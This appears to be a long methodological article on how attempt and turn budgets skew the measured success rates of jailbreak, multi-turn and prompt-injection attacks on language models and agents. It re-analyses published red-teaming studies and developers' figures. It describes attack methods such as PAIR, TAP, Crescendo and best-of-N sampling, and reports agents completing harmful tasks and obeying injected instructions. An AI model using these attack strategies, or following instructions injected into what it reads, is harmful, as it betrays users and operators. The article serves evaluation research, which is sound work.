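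The judge adds more uncertainty. On 749 cases that people had already labelled, it agreed with the human label in 76.5 per cent, disagreed in 17.1 per cent and was inconclusive in 6.4 per cent. Topol doesn't report how many of the disagreements were false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per response would be enough to explain Llama's entire measured failure rate. False alarms would have to be much more common to explain Phi-3 Mini's 52 per cent.

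### Rising, constant and falling hazards

How many failures a test misses after its cutoff depends on which way the hazard is heading. Here are three hypothetical models with the same ten-turn ASR:

| Hazard | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Average turn of failures seen | Failed by turn 10 | Failed by turn 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling | 16.7% | 1.7% | 3.0 | 40% | 46% |
| Constant | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.1 | 40% | 64% |
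| Rising | 0.9% | 9.0% | 6.7 | 40% | 87% |

(The falling hazard is 16.7 per cent divided by the turn number, and the rising hazard is 0.9 per cent multiplied by it.)

If the hazard falls, most failures in the first twenty turns happen by turn ten, but if it rises, an evaluator who stops at turn ten stops just as failures are becoming common. In this table, the model whose failures come at turn 3.0 on average is by far the safest in a twenty-turn conversation, although that average sounds worse than 6.7.

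The only legitimate use of the failures-only average is to compare it with the average that a constant hazard would produce at the same budget and failure rate. In Owiredu-Ashley's test, the average failure came at turn 1.25. A constant hazard would put it at turn 5.2, which suggests that the hazard fell over the conversation. In Li and colleagues' test, 88 of 140 conversations failed within eight turns, at turn 5.7 on average. A constant hazard would put that average at turn 3.9, so the hazard seems to have risen.

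This comparison describes the hazard only up to the cutoff, and the table's figures for turn twenty depend on each hazard continuing on the same path after that.

### How a mixture of prompts produces a falling hazard

The hazard can fall a lot as an attack goes on even if the model doesn't become more careful, because the riskier prompts drop out of the test first.

Suppose 20 per cent of prompts have a 30 per cent chance of causing a failure at every turn, and the other 80 per cent have a 1 per cent chance. Neither risk ever changes. At turn one, the hazard for the whole set is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 6.8 per cent. The hazard then falls as the share of risky prompts shrinks:

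| Turn | Risky prompts as a share of those remaining | Hazard for the whole set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 11 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

By turn eleven the hazard has fallen by more than four-fifths, although no individual prompt has become safer. The fall is still useful for prediction, because a prompt that has gone ten turns without an unsafe output probably belongs to the safer group. But it also makes extrapolating from the first few turns to later ones risky.

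In Topol's data, Phi-3 Mini failed on 26 of 60 prompts in the first five attempts and on 5 of the remaining 34 in the next five. Every attempt began in a new conversation, so nothing in the model could have weakened or recovered between attempts. Only the set of prompts changed. Misinformation prompts made up a third of the set at the start and accounted for 15 of the 26 early failures, so only five of them were among the 34 prompts left at attempt six. Topol instead describes attempts one to six as a critical window in which the model's guardrails weaken, and suggests that resetting the conversation during this window might help, although there was no conversation history to reset.

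Topol also suggests that Qwen, with its low and fairly constant hazard, is the best of the three models for long-running applications. The test can't support this, because every conversation in it was a single message and reply. Qwen's four failures are too few to establish the shape of its hazard.

If every prompt has a constant risk, the hazard for the whole set can only stay level or fall, whatever the mix of prompts. A rising hazard therefore means that the risk is rising within at least some conversations. The risk could also be rising within conversations when the hazard is level, if the loss of risky prompts offsets the increase.

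Evaluators can separate the two explanations by running the same prompt many times against the same model. If the hazard still falls, differences between prompts can't be the cause. Conversations can still diverge by chance after the first reply, so some differences in risk between them remain. Owiredu-Ashley ran each combination of model and objective once, so the early failures in that study could come from a few easy combinations or from a real decline in risk.

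### What turn-by-turn studies have found

Researchers disagree about whether models become more or less likely to fail as a conversation goes on, partly because they measured different things. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to score each response separately and did not stop at the first bad one. The other studies in this table recorded first failures.

| Study | Size | Length | What counts as a failure | Pattern over time |
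| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owiredu-Ashley | 15 conversations, 3 models | Up to 10 turns | Two of three judges see detailed compliance | All 4 failures by turn 2 |
| Cao and colleagues | 4,053 dialogues, 19 models | 3–10 turns | No first failure recorded, only a score per turn | Scores drop after turn 4 |
| *SaFeR-Steer* | 3,227 dialogues, 2 base models and their retrained versions | 1–10 turns | First response scored below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3 | Base models' survival curves fall quickly |
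| Li and colleagues | 36,951 turns, 9 models | Up to 8 turns | First wrong answer after a correct one | Risk appears to rise |

Owiredu-Ashley's study is the smallest of the four and the only one in which an attacker model tried to obtain an unsafe output by writing each message in response to the target's replies. The only failure after turn one was by GPT-5.2, and it followed a flat refusal. No conversation ended between turns three and nine, so the loss of easy cases can't explain why scores in the other eleven conversations later moved towards refusal.

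The attacker might explain the early failures, however. Owiredu-Ashley trained it on single messages and blames this for its drift in long conversations. An attacker that works best in its first message will produce early failures against almost any model. Owiredu-Ashley also notes that when the opening message succeeds, nobody learns how the model would have responded to sustained pressure.

Cao and colleagues found the opposite trend. Safety scores fluctuated for the first three turns and fell noticeably after turn four, most of all on ethics and aggression. Judges scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score below 7 counted as a successful attack. The dialogues are in Chinese and English, and human annotators wrote the user's side while talking to one of three other models. The model under test then received these dialogues as its history, so at turn six its history contained five replies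 it had not written. The published turn-by-turn results cover only one of the benchmark's seven attack types.

This design avoids censoring at the first failure, because a dialogue that fails at turn two still gets a score at turn three. The scores therefore measure how a model responds at a given turn on average, including in dialogues where it has already failed, and not the hazard, which is the probability that a model that has not yet failed does so at that turn. The scores also depend on the requests, which tend to become more dangerous in later turns because the annotators steered each dialogue towards an unsafe response. Annotators could also end a dialogue once the attack had clearly succeeded or the other model had firmly refused, so the dialogues that reach turn eight may differ from those that stop at turn four. The decline after turn four could come from the length of the conversation,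 the content of the requests or the selection of dialogues.

*SaFeR-Steer* has the most direct survival data of the four, although its models also process images. It retrained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to withstand multi-turn attacks and compared each with its base model. Its definition of failure is unusually strict, because the judge is instructed to score a refusal with no explanation or alternative as 0 or 1, which counts as a failure at the default threshold of 2. At that threshold, an estimated 4 per cent of base-model dialogues and 71 per cent of retrained-model dialogues get through ten turns without a failure. If only responses that the judge considers at least mildly harmful count as failures, the figures are 9 and 80 per cent. The improvement is therefore not an effect of the threshold, but the default threshold overstates how often either model produces something unsafe.

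*SaFeR-Steer* also reports that retraining moves failures to later turns, but this finding is less certain. Some of that shift would happen with any improvement, since a lower hazard makes the average observed failure later within a fixed budget even if the risk is constant over time (in the first table, the average rises from 3.8 to 5.4). The test dialogues also vary in length. About 53 per cent have six turns or fewer, so many were censored well before turn ten, and the survival curve treats them as if they would have continued like the longer ones. But the dialogues begin harmlessly and introduce the risky request at varying points. A six-turn dialogue has probably reached its most dangerous request by turn six, while a ten-turn dialogue may not have. The failure times then partly reflect how soon each script reaches its dangerous requests.

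The same study may show the effect of counting short dialogues as safe. For the larger base model, 68 per cent of dialogues contained an unsafe response, but the survival estimate of the failure rate by turn eight is 87 per cent. Censoring would make the first figure lower than the second, but the two may also use different thresholds, so the 19-point gap can't all be attributed to censoring.

The researchers also tested the smaller models on another benchmark, SafeMT. The base model's attack success rate was 26 per cent in dialogues of two turns, 42 per cent in those of four and 34 per cent in those of eight. A failure curve can't go down, since a conversation that has failed by turn four has also failed by turn eight. These percentages must therefore come from different dialogues or measure a different event, so they can't be joined into a failure curve.

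Li and colleagues provide the best evidence of a rising hazard, but they studied models giving up correct answers rather than producing harmful outputs. The late average of 5.7 turns is notable because the data combine nine models and 39 subjects, a mixture that would normally make the hazard fall. However, developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, so a model that is easily talked out of a fact could still refuse those requests.

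Their own argument for rising risk is weaker. They point out that accelerated failure time models, which describe failure times directly, predicted late turns better than Cox models, which describe how conditions multiply the hazard. But a Cox model allows the underlying hazard to take any shape, including a rising one. One type of accelerated failure time model also has a prediction error of 0.000 for turn eight, which means a perfect forecast for every conversation. That is implausible when 52 of the 140 test conversations had not failed. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted those 52 as having failed by turn eight, or left them out. Either would favour models that predict too many failures.

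Stopping at the first failure may also have affected another finding by Li and colleagues, that conversations in which the topic had drifted a long way in total were less likely to fail. They suggest that models adapt to gradual change. But a conversation that fails at turn two has had less time to drift than one that lasts eight turns, so comparing each conversation's total drift with its failure time will make drift appear protective even when it has no effect. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The Cox analysis avoids it by comparing conversations at the same turn. The accelerated failure time analysis, which Li and colleagues cite as confirmation that the effect is real, may not avoid it because it uses one summary per conversation.

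The four studies use different attackers, targets, scripts and definitions of failure, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Failures will come early when a strong opening attack is followed by weaker ones, and late when the worst request is at the end of the script. To measure how the models themselves change over a conversation, an evaluator would have to keep the strength of the attack constant from turn to turn, which none of these studies did.

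### A success rate discounted for extra steps

Some researchers have tried to build timing into the ASR itself. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that gives less credit to attacks that need many calls to the target model. They argue that every extra call gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. A successful attack scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the largest number of extra calls allowed. An unsuccessful attack scores zero. Success on the first call therefore earns 1, success on the last possible call earns 0.8, and the final score is the average over all requests.

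This does not correct for censoring. An attack that would have succeeded on call N + 1 scores zero, like one that would never have succeeded. The score also rises with the budget, because a larger N allows more successes and discounts the earlier ones less. For a model with a 5 per cent hazard per call, the expected score is 38 per cent with ten calls and 75 per cent with thirty. As with ordinary ASRs, two scores are comparable only if their budgets are equal.

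In the published results, K often isn't the time of the first failure either. Menon and Cheng tested three attack methods on three models, using 100 requests. PAIR, which had a budget of 20 iterations, had discounted scores of 13.6, 24.8 and 48.0 per cent, compared with ASRs of 17, 31 and 60 per cent. Each score is exactly 0.8 times the ASR, so every success received the maximum discount, and the discounted scores add no information about timing. This is consistent with their remark that PAIR used all 20 iterations in every run, although by their definition an attack stops as soon as it succeeds. For GCG, which had 250 iterations, K is the step that scored best on the attack's own optimisation measure, and an earlier step might already have worked.

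Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the discounted score alongside the ordinary ASR. A reader who wants to know when failures happen would learn more from the number of failures at each call and the number of attacks still running at that point. Readers can use those counts to calculate the hazard, the survival curve and the restricted mean up to the budget, or to apply a different discount.

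## How much the measured failure rate changes with the budget

Most evaluations of multi-turn attacks allow five to ten turns per conversation, and many also let the attacker try again. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, for example, assembled 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns and ran the scripts up to ten times. Other recent limits look like this:

| Study | Longest conversation | Further tries |
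| --- | --- | --- |
| *CompanionSafe* | 7 turns | None |
| Li and colleagues | 8 turns | None |
| Owiredu-Ashley | 10 turns | None |
| Song and colleagues | 6 turns | Up to 10 trials of each script |
| *Helpful to a Fault* | 10 turns | Up to 10 strategies |
| He and colleagues | 1 prompt | Up to 20 or 100 target calls |

An evaluator can measure how many failures a limit hides by running every attack to a large budget and then calculating what the failure rate would have been at a smaller one. Because the attacks are identical, the gap between the two rates consists entirely of failures that the smaller budget would have missed. Running the evaluation twice with different budgets often means changing the attack too, for example by allowing restarts, so the gap then combines the effect of censoring with the effect of a different attack.

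Cutting a ten-turn attack short at turn five probably underestimates the failure rate for an attacker who planned for five turns. An attacker with ten turns can spend the first five on harmless conversation, but an attacker with only five would then have no turns left to elicit an unsafe output. The turn-five rate is still correct for an evaluator who interrupts a ten-turn attack halfway.

### The same runs cut at different points

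The most detailed figures come from He and colleagues, who ran eight attack methods on 100 harmful requests against five models (two versions of Llama 3.1, two of gpt-oss, and GPT-4o), with up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Each call is a separate prompt, not a turn in a conversation. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five models, in per cent, with the classifier Llama Guard 4 as judge.

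| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 100 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 71.6 |
| BoN | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 78.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 60.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 39.8 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 77.2 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 44.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 54.4 |

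An evaluator who stopped at ten calls would have missed half of the failures that BoN (best-of-N sampling) produced within 100, but only 7 per cent of ReNeLLM's. Increasing the budget from ten calls to 100 raised the failure rates by 7 to 44 percentage points. For comparison, replacing the model that writes the attacks changed the 100-call averages on the same requests by at most 10.8 points.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on the cutoff. PAIR is last after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. TAP is second up to ten calls, but BoN ties it at 30 and is ahead at 50. Only ReNeLLM keeps the same rank at every cutoff. Small gaps in the table mean little, however. When He and colleagues resampled the requests in a related test, the confidence intervals of some methods overlapped at individual budgets, although the curves kept their general shape.

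BoN varies each request at random, without using earlier responses. If its hazard had stayed at the first-call level of 9.2 per cent, 62 per cent of requests would have succeeded by call ten and practically all by call 100. The actual figures are 38.4 and 78.6 per cent, and the hazard averages about 0.75 per cent between calls 50 and 100. A mixture of easy and hard requests would produce this pattern. PAIR, by contrast, revises each prompt based on the last response. A one-call test would make it look almost useless, because its hazard is 0.8 per cent at the first call but averages about 8 per cent over the next four.

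Some of the early figures are low because He and colleagues configured the attacks for 100 calls. AutoDAN-Turbo, for instance, starts with warm-up rounds that count towards the budget, and someone with only five calls would probably skip them.

On three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) the budget was 20 calls. ReCode is the researchers' own attack.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
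| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCode | 19.0 | 46.0 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 4.7 | 14.7 | 21.0 | 35.3 |
| TAP | 3.7 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 35.0 |
| BoN | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

These models fail less often, so the budget hides a larger share of their failures. A five-call test would have missed 64 per cent of the failures that TAP produced within twenty. TAP's hazard also stayed close to 2 per cent per call from the second call to the twentieth, which means that its failure curve was still climbing steadily when the budget ran out. (The two tables aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o judged the second set of tests and only its highest harmfulness score counted as a success.)

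He and colleagues also report the average number of target calls per request, counting the full budget for requests that never succeeded. This average is the restricted mean, and it can distinguish between attacks with the same ASR. On one set of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, BoN and Rainbow Teaming both reached an ASR of 96 per cent within 100 calls, but BoN averaged 27.4 calls and Rainbow Teaming 17.9.

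The restricted mean can also reveal errors in the records. If 3 per cent of requests succeed within 100 calls, the other 97 per cent must each contribute 100, so the average can't be lower than 97. But in the runs with a second attacker model, GPTFuzzer has an ASR of 3 per cent on gpt-oss-120b and an average of 61.4 calls. Four other entries from those runs also have averages that are too low for their ASRs. Either the averages are wrong, or some runs ended before call 100, in which case the published ASR for those entries would be a stopped-as-safe rate. The runs behind the first table don't have this problem.

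### Repeating a fixed script

Song and colleagues used the same script in every trial, so nothing in the attack could adapt or plan. Stopping after five of ten trials therefore gives the same expected result as planning for five. They report the share of scripts that obtained an unsafe output within one, five and ten trials, according to two judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini (per cent):

| Model | Llama Guard, 1 / 5 / 10 trials | GPT judge, 1 / 5 / 10 trials |
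| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 83.3 / 95.7 / 96.8 | 26.6 / 66.5 / 77.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1 / 93.4 / 95.4 | 48.0 / 80.1 / 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 / 91.3 / 93.8 | 63.0 / 88.5 / 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7 / 85.1 / 89.0 | 69.6 / 84.9 / 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8 / 85.7 / 88.4 | 80.4 / 91.2 / 93.2 |

The rates are high partly because the researchers kept scripts that had already worked well against a group of test models. The rates don't measure how often these models fail under ordinary attacks, but the comparison between one trial and ten is still valid.

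Extra trials can reverse the ranking of models as well as attacks. Both judges rate Llama 3.1 8B as safer than GPT-4.1 mini after one trial but less safe after ten, because GPT-4.1 mini's refusals were more consistent across trials. By Llama Guard's ratings, 80 per cent of the scripts that failed against Llama on the first trial succeeded on one of the next nine, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini.

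Most of the increase comes in the first five trials. With weaker scripts, the rate rises by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion. When Song and colleagues ran an older set, CoSafe, against GPT-4.1 mini, Llama Guard flagged 1.9 per cent of the conversations after one trial and 4.4 per cent after ten.

### New strategies after a failed one

*Helpful to a Fault* gives an attacker a budget of up to ten strategies with up to ten turns each. The targets are AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks with software tools. The 176 test prompts consist of 44 harmful tasks, each phrased in four ways. A strategy divides the task into phases and succeeds only when the agent has completed all of them.

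The researchers counted successes and also scored each run on how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, keeping the highest score across all strategies tried. The last column averages two published success rates, one for prompts that named the tools and one for prompts that did not.

| Target model | Score, single request | Score, 5 strategies | Score, 10 strategies | Full success within 10 strategies |
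| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

Halving the number of strategies from ten to five lowers the score by 3 to 5 points, or 9.4 per cent on average. *Helpful to a Fault* describes this as a slight degradation. The two safest models have the largest percentage losses, at about 13 per cent each. The confidence intervals extend 4 to 6 points either way, so if the five- and ten-strategy scores came from separate runs, the gain from the extra strategies could be chance for any one model. If the five-strategy scores are from the first half of the same runs, the gains are real, because trying more strategies cannot lower the highest score already reached.

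These losses probably understate the effect on the failure rate. An agent that completes most of a task under the third strategy already has most of the points, even if it doesn't finish until the eighth. Its score hardly changes between the third strategy and the eighth, but the failure count goes from zero to one.

The researchers also plot discovery curves, which are failure curves with the number of strategies on the horizontal axis. They summarize each curve with a measure called Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD):

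RMJD(B) = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(B),

where B is the largest number of strategies allowed and F(s) is the share of test prompts on which one of the first s strategies succeeded. With ten strategies, a prompt adds 10 to the average if the first strategy works, 1 if only the tenth does and 0 if none does. A higher value therefore means that failures are more common, or come earlier, or both.

RMJD equals B minus the restricted mean, plus F(B), so it adds no information to those two quantities. As with the restricted mean, changing the budget can reverse a comparison. The hypothetical Models X and Y have RMJDs of 3.0 and 1.7 over ten turns, but 9.0 and 11.9 over thirty. RMJD also doesn't count failures that would have come after the budget ran out.

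In this test, the models rank in the same order at every number of strategies, with Qwen3-Next failing most often and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least often. The researchers estimated the curves with the Kaplan–Meier method, but because every prompt runs until it succeeds or reaches the tenth strategy, the result is identical to the plain percentage of successes. Their confidence intervals treat the 176 prompts as independent. Four phrasings of one task are likely to succeed or fail together, so the intervals should probably be wider.

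### When the attack changes with the budget

Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks under two sets of rules, using 159 harmful requests. Under the generous rules, each attack followed its original design, with up to 50 interactions with the target. Under the limited rules, each attack had ten interactions in total, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Each cell gives the generous result first and the limited one second (per cent):

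| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 74.2, 79.3 | 24.1, 24.8 | 72.3, 73.0 | 61.0, 57.9 |
| CoA | 92.5, 80.5 | 81.1, 45.9 | 97.5, 84.3 | 83.7, 62.9 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8, 30.8 | 35.2, 15.1 | 59.8, 23.9 | 52.2, 25.2 |
| FITD | 86.8, 79.3 | 71.1, 65.4 | 92.5, 92.5 | 93.1, 88.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9, 71.7 | 56.6, 31.8 | 89.9, 69.2 | 76.6, 45.3 |

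With fewer interactions allowed, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half on every model, while Crescendo's hardly fell. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate was 5 points higher with the smaller budget. Cutting the larger-budget runs short could not have raised the rate, because the cumulative failure rate can't fall as interactions are added. The increase must come from chance or from the changed rules, and with 159 requests, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

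The drops for the other attacks have several possible causes. ActorBreaker normally switches to a new approach when one doesn't work, and XTeaming restarts with a new strategy. Banning restarts hurts both attacks even if they have interactions left. The table therefore shows reasonably well how published ASRs change when an evaluator imposes tight limits, but it doesn't show how many failures occurred between interactions ten and fifty.

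Moving from single-turn to multi-turn testing changes the results even more. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested a group of closed commercial models both ways and found that the models ranked differently on the two tests. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but it is also a different kind of attack, so we can't tell from this result alone how much the extra turns contributed.

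Attacks that make the same number of calls can still require different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured budgets in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and plotted the failure rate against the total. Within a single model, the computation needed for a successful attack varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. Larger models took much more computation to attack with computationally heavy methods, but barely more with ready-made templates. Some models that looked robust when budgets were counted in queries failed badly when they were counted in floating-point operations.

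If compute is the limit that matters, a fixed number of calls stops attacks that use little compute per call much too early and those that use more relatively late. He and colleagues count target calls because a commercial model's compute use is secret, and they also argue that different resources aren't interchangeable. Their data support this. To reach a 60 per cent success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and 17.5 calls to the attacker model, while PAIR needed 13 and 7.1. ReNeLLM therefore has an advantage over PAIR under a cap on target calls, but a disadvantage under a cap on attacker calls.

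### Developers' results by number of attempts

Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, break down the success rate of prompt injection by number of attempts. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The attack succeeds, and the model fails the test, if the agent obeys those instructions. Four Claude models have results at two or more budgets. The last column gives the rate that would result if every attempt had the same chance of success as the first.

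| Model | First attempt | More attempts | Expected at a constant chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the newest of these figures, for Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8. On the same benchmark, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from a benchmark of very strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. Because the tests differ,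 the Opus 4.5 figures cannot be compared directly with those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

For Opus 5, a single-attempt test catches a tenth of the failures that occur within fifteen attempts. Up to about fifteen attempts, the failure rates are not far below what they would be if every attempt had the same chance of causing a failure. By 100 or 200 attempts they are much further below that level, which suggests that some attacks don't work however often the attacker repeats them.

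The figures for Opus 4.6 come from its February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat, and apply to an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. With the safeguards, 57.1 per cent of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none did. If those attempts were independent, 200 refusals in a row would be far stronger evidence of robustness than one, because they would make a success rate above 1.5 per cent per attempt unlikely.

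Few developers publish such breakdowns. VentureBeat compared documents from four of them in spring 2026 and found results for repeated attempts only in Anthropic's. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of a later model, gives a single refusal rate for each model on a set of attempts to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks (91.5 per cent for Astra and 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol).

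A model's failure rate on a single attempt doesn't determine its failure rate after repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker tries each request ten times, and every response that isn't a refusal counts as a failure. If the same 8.5 per cent of requests always get through to Astra, its failure rate stays at 8.5 per cent. If every request has an 8.5 per cent chance at each attempt, the rate rises to 59 per cent. Sol's range starts at its single-attempt rate of 41 per cent. Astra is very probably more robust than Sol, but because the ranges overlap, the single-attempt rates don't guarantee that Astra would still have the lower failure rate after ten attempts.

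### Why more attempts produce more failures

A larger budget could help the attacker just by allowing more attempts, each with the same chance of success. If so, a multi-turn attack should do about as well as a single-turn attack repeated the same number of times, and adaptation between turns should add little.

Song and colleagues obtained large increases in the measured failure rate by replaying a fixed script. On the five older models, best-of-N (BoN) sampling beat six of the seven attacks that use an attacker model once the budget reached 50 calls. Zhang and colleagues compared two attack generators, one that repeatedly sampled conversations from a single fixed strategy and one that drew on a list of strategies. The single-strategy generator reached a high success rate within a few runs. The other improved more gradually and ended with a similar success rate.

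The same mechanism could explain a finding in *Helpful to a Fault*. GPT-5.1 failed on 44 per cent of the test prompts in English and on 77 per cent in at least one of seven languages. The researchers use the second figure to measure what an attacker gains by switching languages, but trying seven languages also means up to seventy runs instead of ten. No single language had a failure rate above 53 per cent. To isolate the effect of language, the researchers would need to compare these results with seven sets of English runs.

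Resampling can't be the whole explanation, however. PAIR's success rate jumps after the first call, when it has its first response to learn from. On the three newer models, BoN reached only 7 per cent in 20 calls, while TAP and ReNeLLM reached 35 per cent. Random repetition seems to work well against models that are fairly easy to break but poorly against better-defended ones.

The explanation matters for predicting failures beyond a cutoff. If attempts are independent repetitions, each request has a fixed chance of success, and the early attempts give some indication of how those chances are distributed. The scaling laws that researchers fit to such data depend on this. If attackers learn as they go, or the conversation makes the model more likely to comply, the hazard can rise later, and early attempts may not show this.

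### How much of the increase comes from the judge

The strongest objection to all these figures is that the judge's false alarms also accumulate as the budget grows. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe responses, a perfectly safe model's recorded failure rate rises from 9.6 per cent over ten turns to 63 per cent over a hundred. Some of the failures that appear to be censored at the small budget could therefore be false alarms recorded at the large one.

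False alarms alone could explain BoN's rise from 38.4 per cent at ten calls to 78.6 per cent at 100. Even if no real failure occurred after the tenth call, the rise would require only about 1.2 false alarms per hundred responses. The results for GPTFuzzer, another attack in the same study, make that explanation less likely. GPTFuzzer reached only 6 per cent on gpt-oss-120b after 100 calls per request. If all of those successes were false alarms, and the alarms were independent, the judge's false-alarm rate on these responses would be about 0.06 per cent. BoN reached 74 per cent on the same model, which would require a false-alarm rate more than twenty times higher. The judge could conceivably be that much worse on BoN's responses, since repeated random tries may produce stranger text.

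Zhang and colleagues tested the judge's influence by counting a success only if three judges agreed. Rates fell sharply from the published figures, most of all for attacks originally scored by a lenient judge. FITD's rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent, and Crescendo's fell from 74.2 to 64.8 per cent.

They then combined this rule with the limit of ten interactions, which makes it possible to check whether the budget still matters under stricter judging. The table averages the five attacks, again with the generous result first and the limited one second:

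| Target model | Attack's own judge | Loss | All three judges | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81.2, 68.3 | 16% | 49.5, 41.8 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 53.6, 36.6 | 32% | 23.1, 14.6 | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4, 68.6 | 17% | 49.7, 41.9 | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.3, 56.0 | 24% | 41.7, 32.2 | 23% |

In this study, stricter judging cuts the measured failure rates by about 40 to 60 per cent, but the smaller budget still misses almost the same proportion of failures. This suggests that the extra failures found with the larger budget are not mostly false alarms, because requiring agreement should then have removed most of the gap.

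Checking successes afterwards also introduces censoring. An attack normally stops when its own judge reports a success. If the other judges later reject that success, the conversation is recorded as a non-failure, although it might have produced a genuine failure a turn or two later. FITD's 17.6 per cent is thus a stopped-as-safe rate, and the 69-point drop overstates how many of the attacks its judge counted as successes would never have produced a genuine failure. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful goals, also re-judged every apparent success. This removes false alarms, but the evaluator has to either resume the conversations that the second judge clears or treat them as censored.

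*SEMA* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, limits the accumulation of false alarms by judging only the last response in each conversation, as *SEMA-Auto* does. The judge then has one chance per conversation to raise a false alarm instead of one per turn, though false alarms can still accumulate over repeated attempts.

A judge that misses failures can also make the measured failure rate rise with the number of trials. In a sample of DeepSeek's responses that people had labelled for Song and colleagues, the GPT judge raised no false alarms but matched the human label only 13.4 per cent of the time, so all the disagreements must be unsafe responses that it missed. The failure rate it recorded for DeepSeek rose from 26.6 per cent after one trial to 77.9 per cent after ten. That rise may be largely due to the judge eventually flagging behaviour that had been present since the first trial.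 Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60 per cent of DeepSeek's harmless responses, but at most 13.4 per cent of the sample was harmless, so that estimate rests on few cases.

The reversal between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini is better supported. Llama Guard's false-positive rates for the two models were 2.4 per cent and zero, respectively. Correcting Llama 3.1 8B's ten-trial rate for independent false positives lowers it from 93.8 to about 92 per cent, which is still above GPT-4.1 mini's 88.4 per cent.

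The judges in *Helpful to a Fault* did better. When the judge that checks phase completion marked a phase complete, human annotators agreed 99 per cent of the time. A plan has three or four phases on average, so if errors are independent, about 3 per cent of the recorded successes would contain a phase that the agent didn't complete. That is too few to explain the differences between models.

### Shortfalls at the smaller budget

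The absolute shortfall in the table is the failure rate at the larger budget minus the rate at the smaller one. The relative shortfall divides this by the rate at the larger budget to give the share of known failures that a test with the smaller budget would have missed. Only the cutoff changes in the first four rows. In the row from Zhang and colleagues, the rules on retries and restarts also changed, and the row from *Helpful to a Fault* uses task scores instead of failure rates.

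| Test | Budgets compared | Smaller | Larger | Absolute shortfall | Relative shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues, ReNeLLM, five older models | 10 and 100 calls | 92.4% | 99.4% | 7.0 points | 7% |
| He and colleagues, BoN, five older models | 10 and 100 calls | 38.4% | 78.6% | 40.2 points | 51% |
| He and colleagues, TAP, three newer models | 10 and 20 calls | 20.3% | 35.0% | 14.7 points | 42% |
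| Song and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama Guard | 1 and 10 trials | 74.8% | 88.4% | 13.6 points | 15% |
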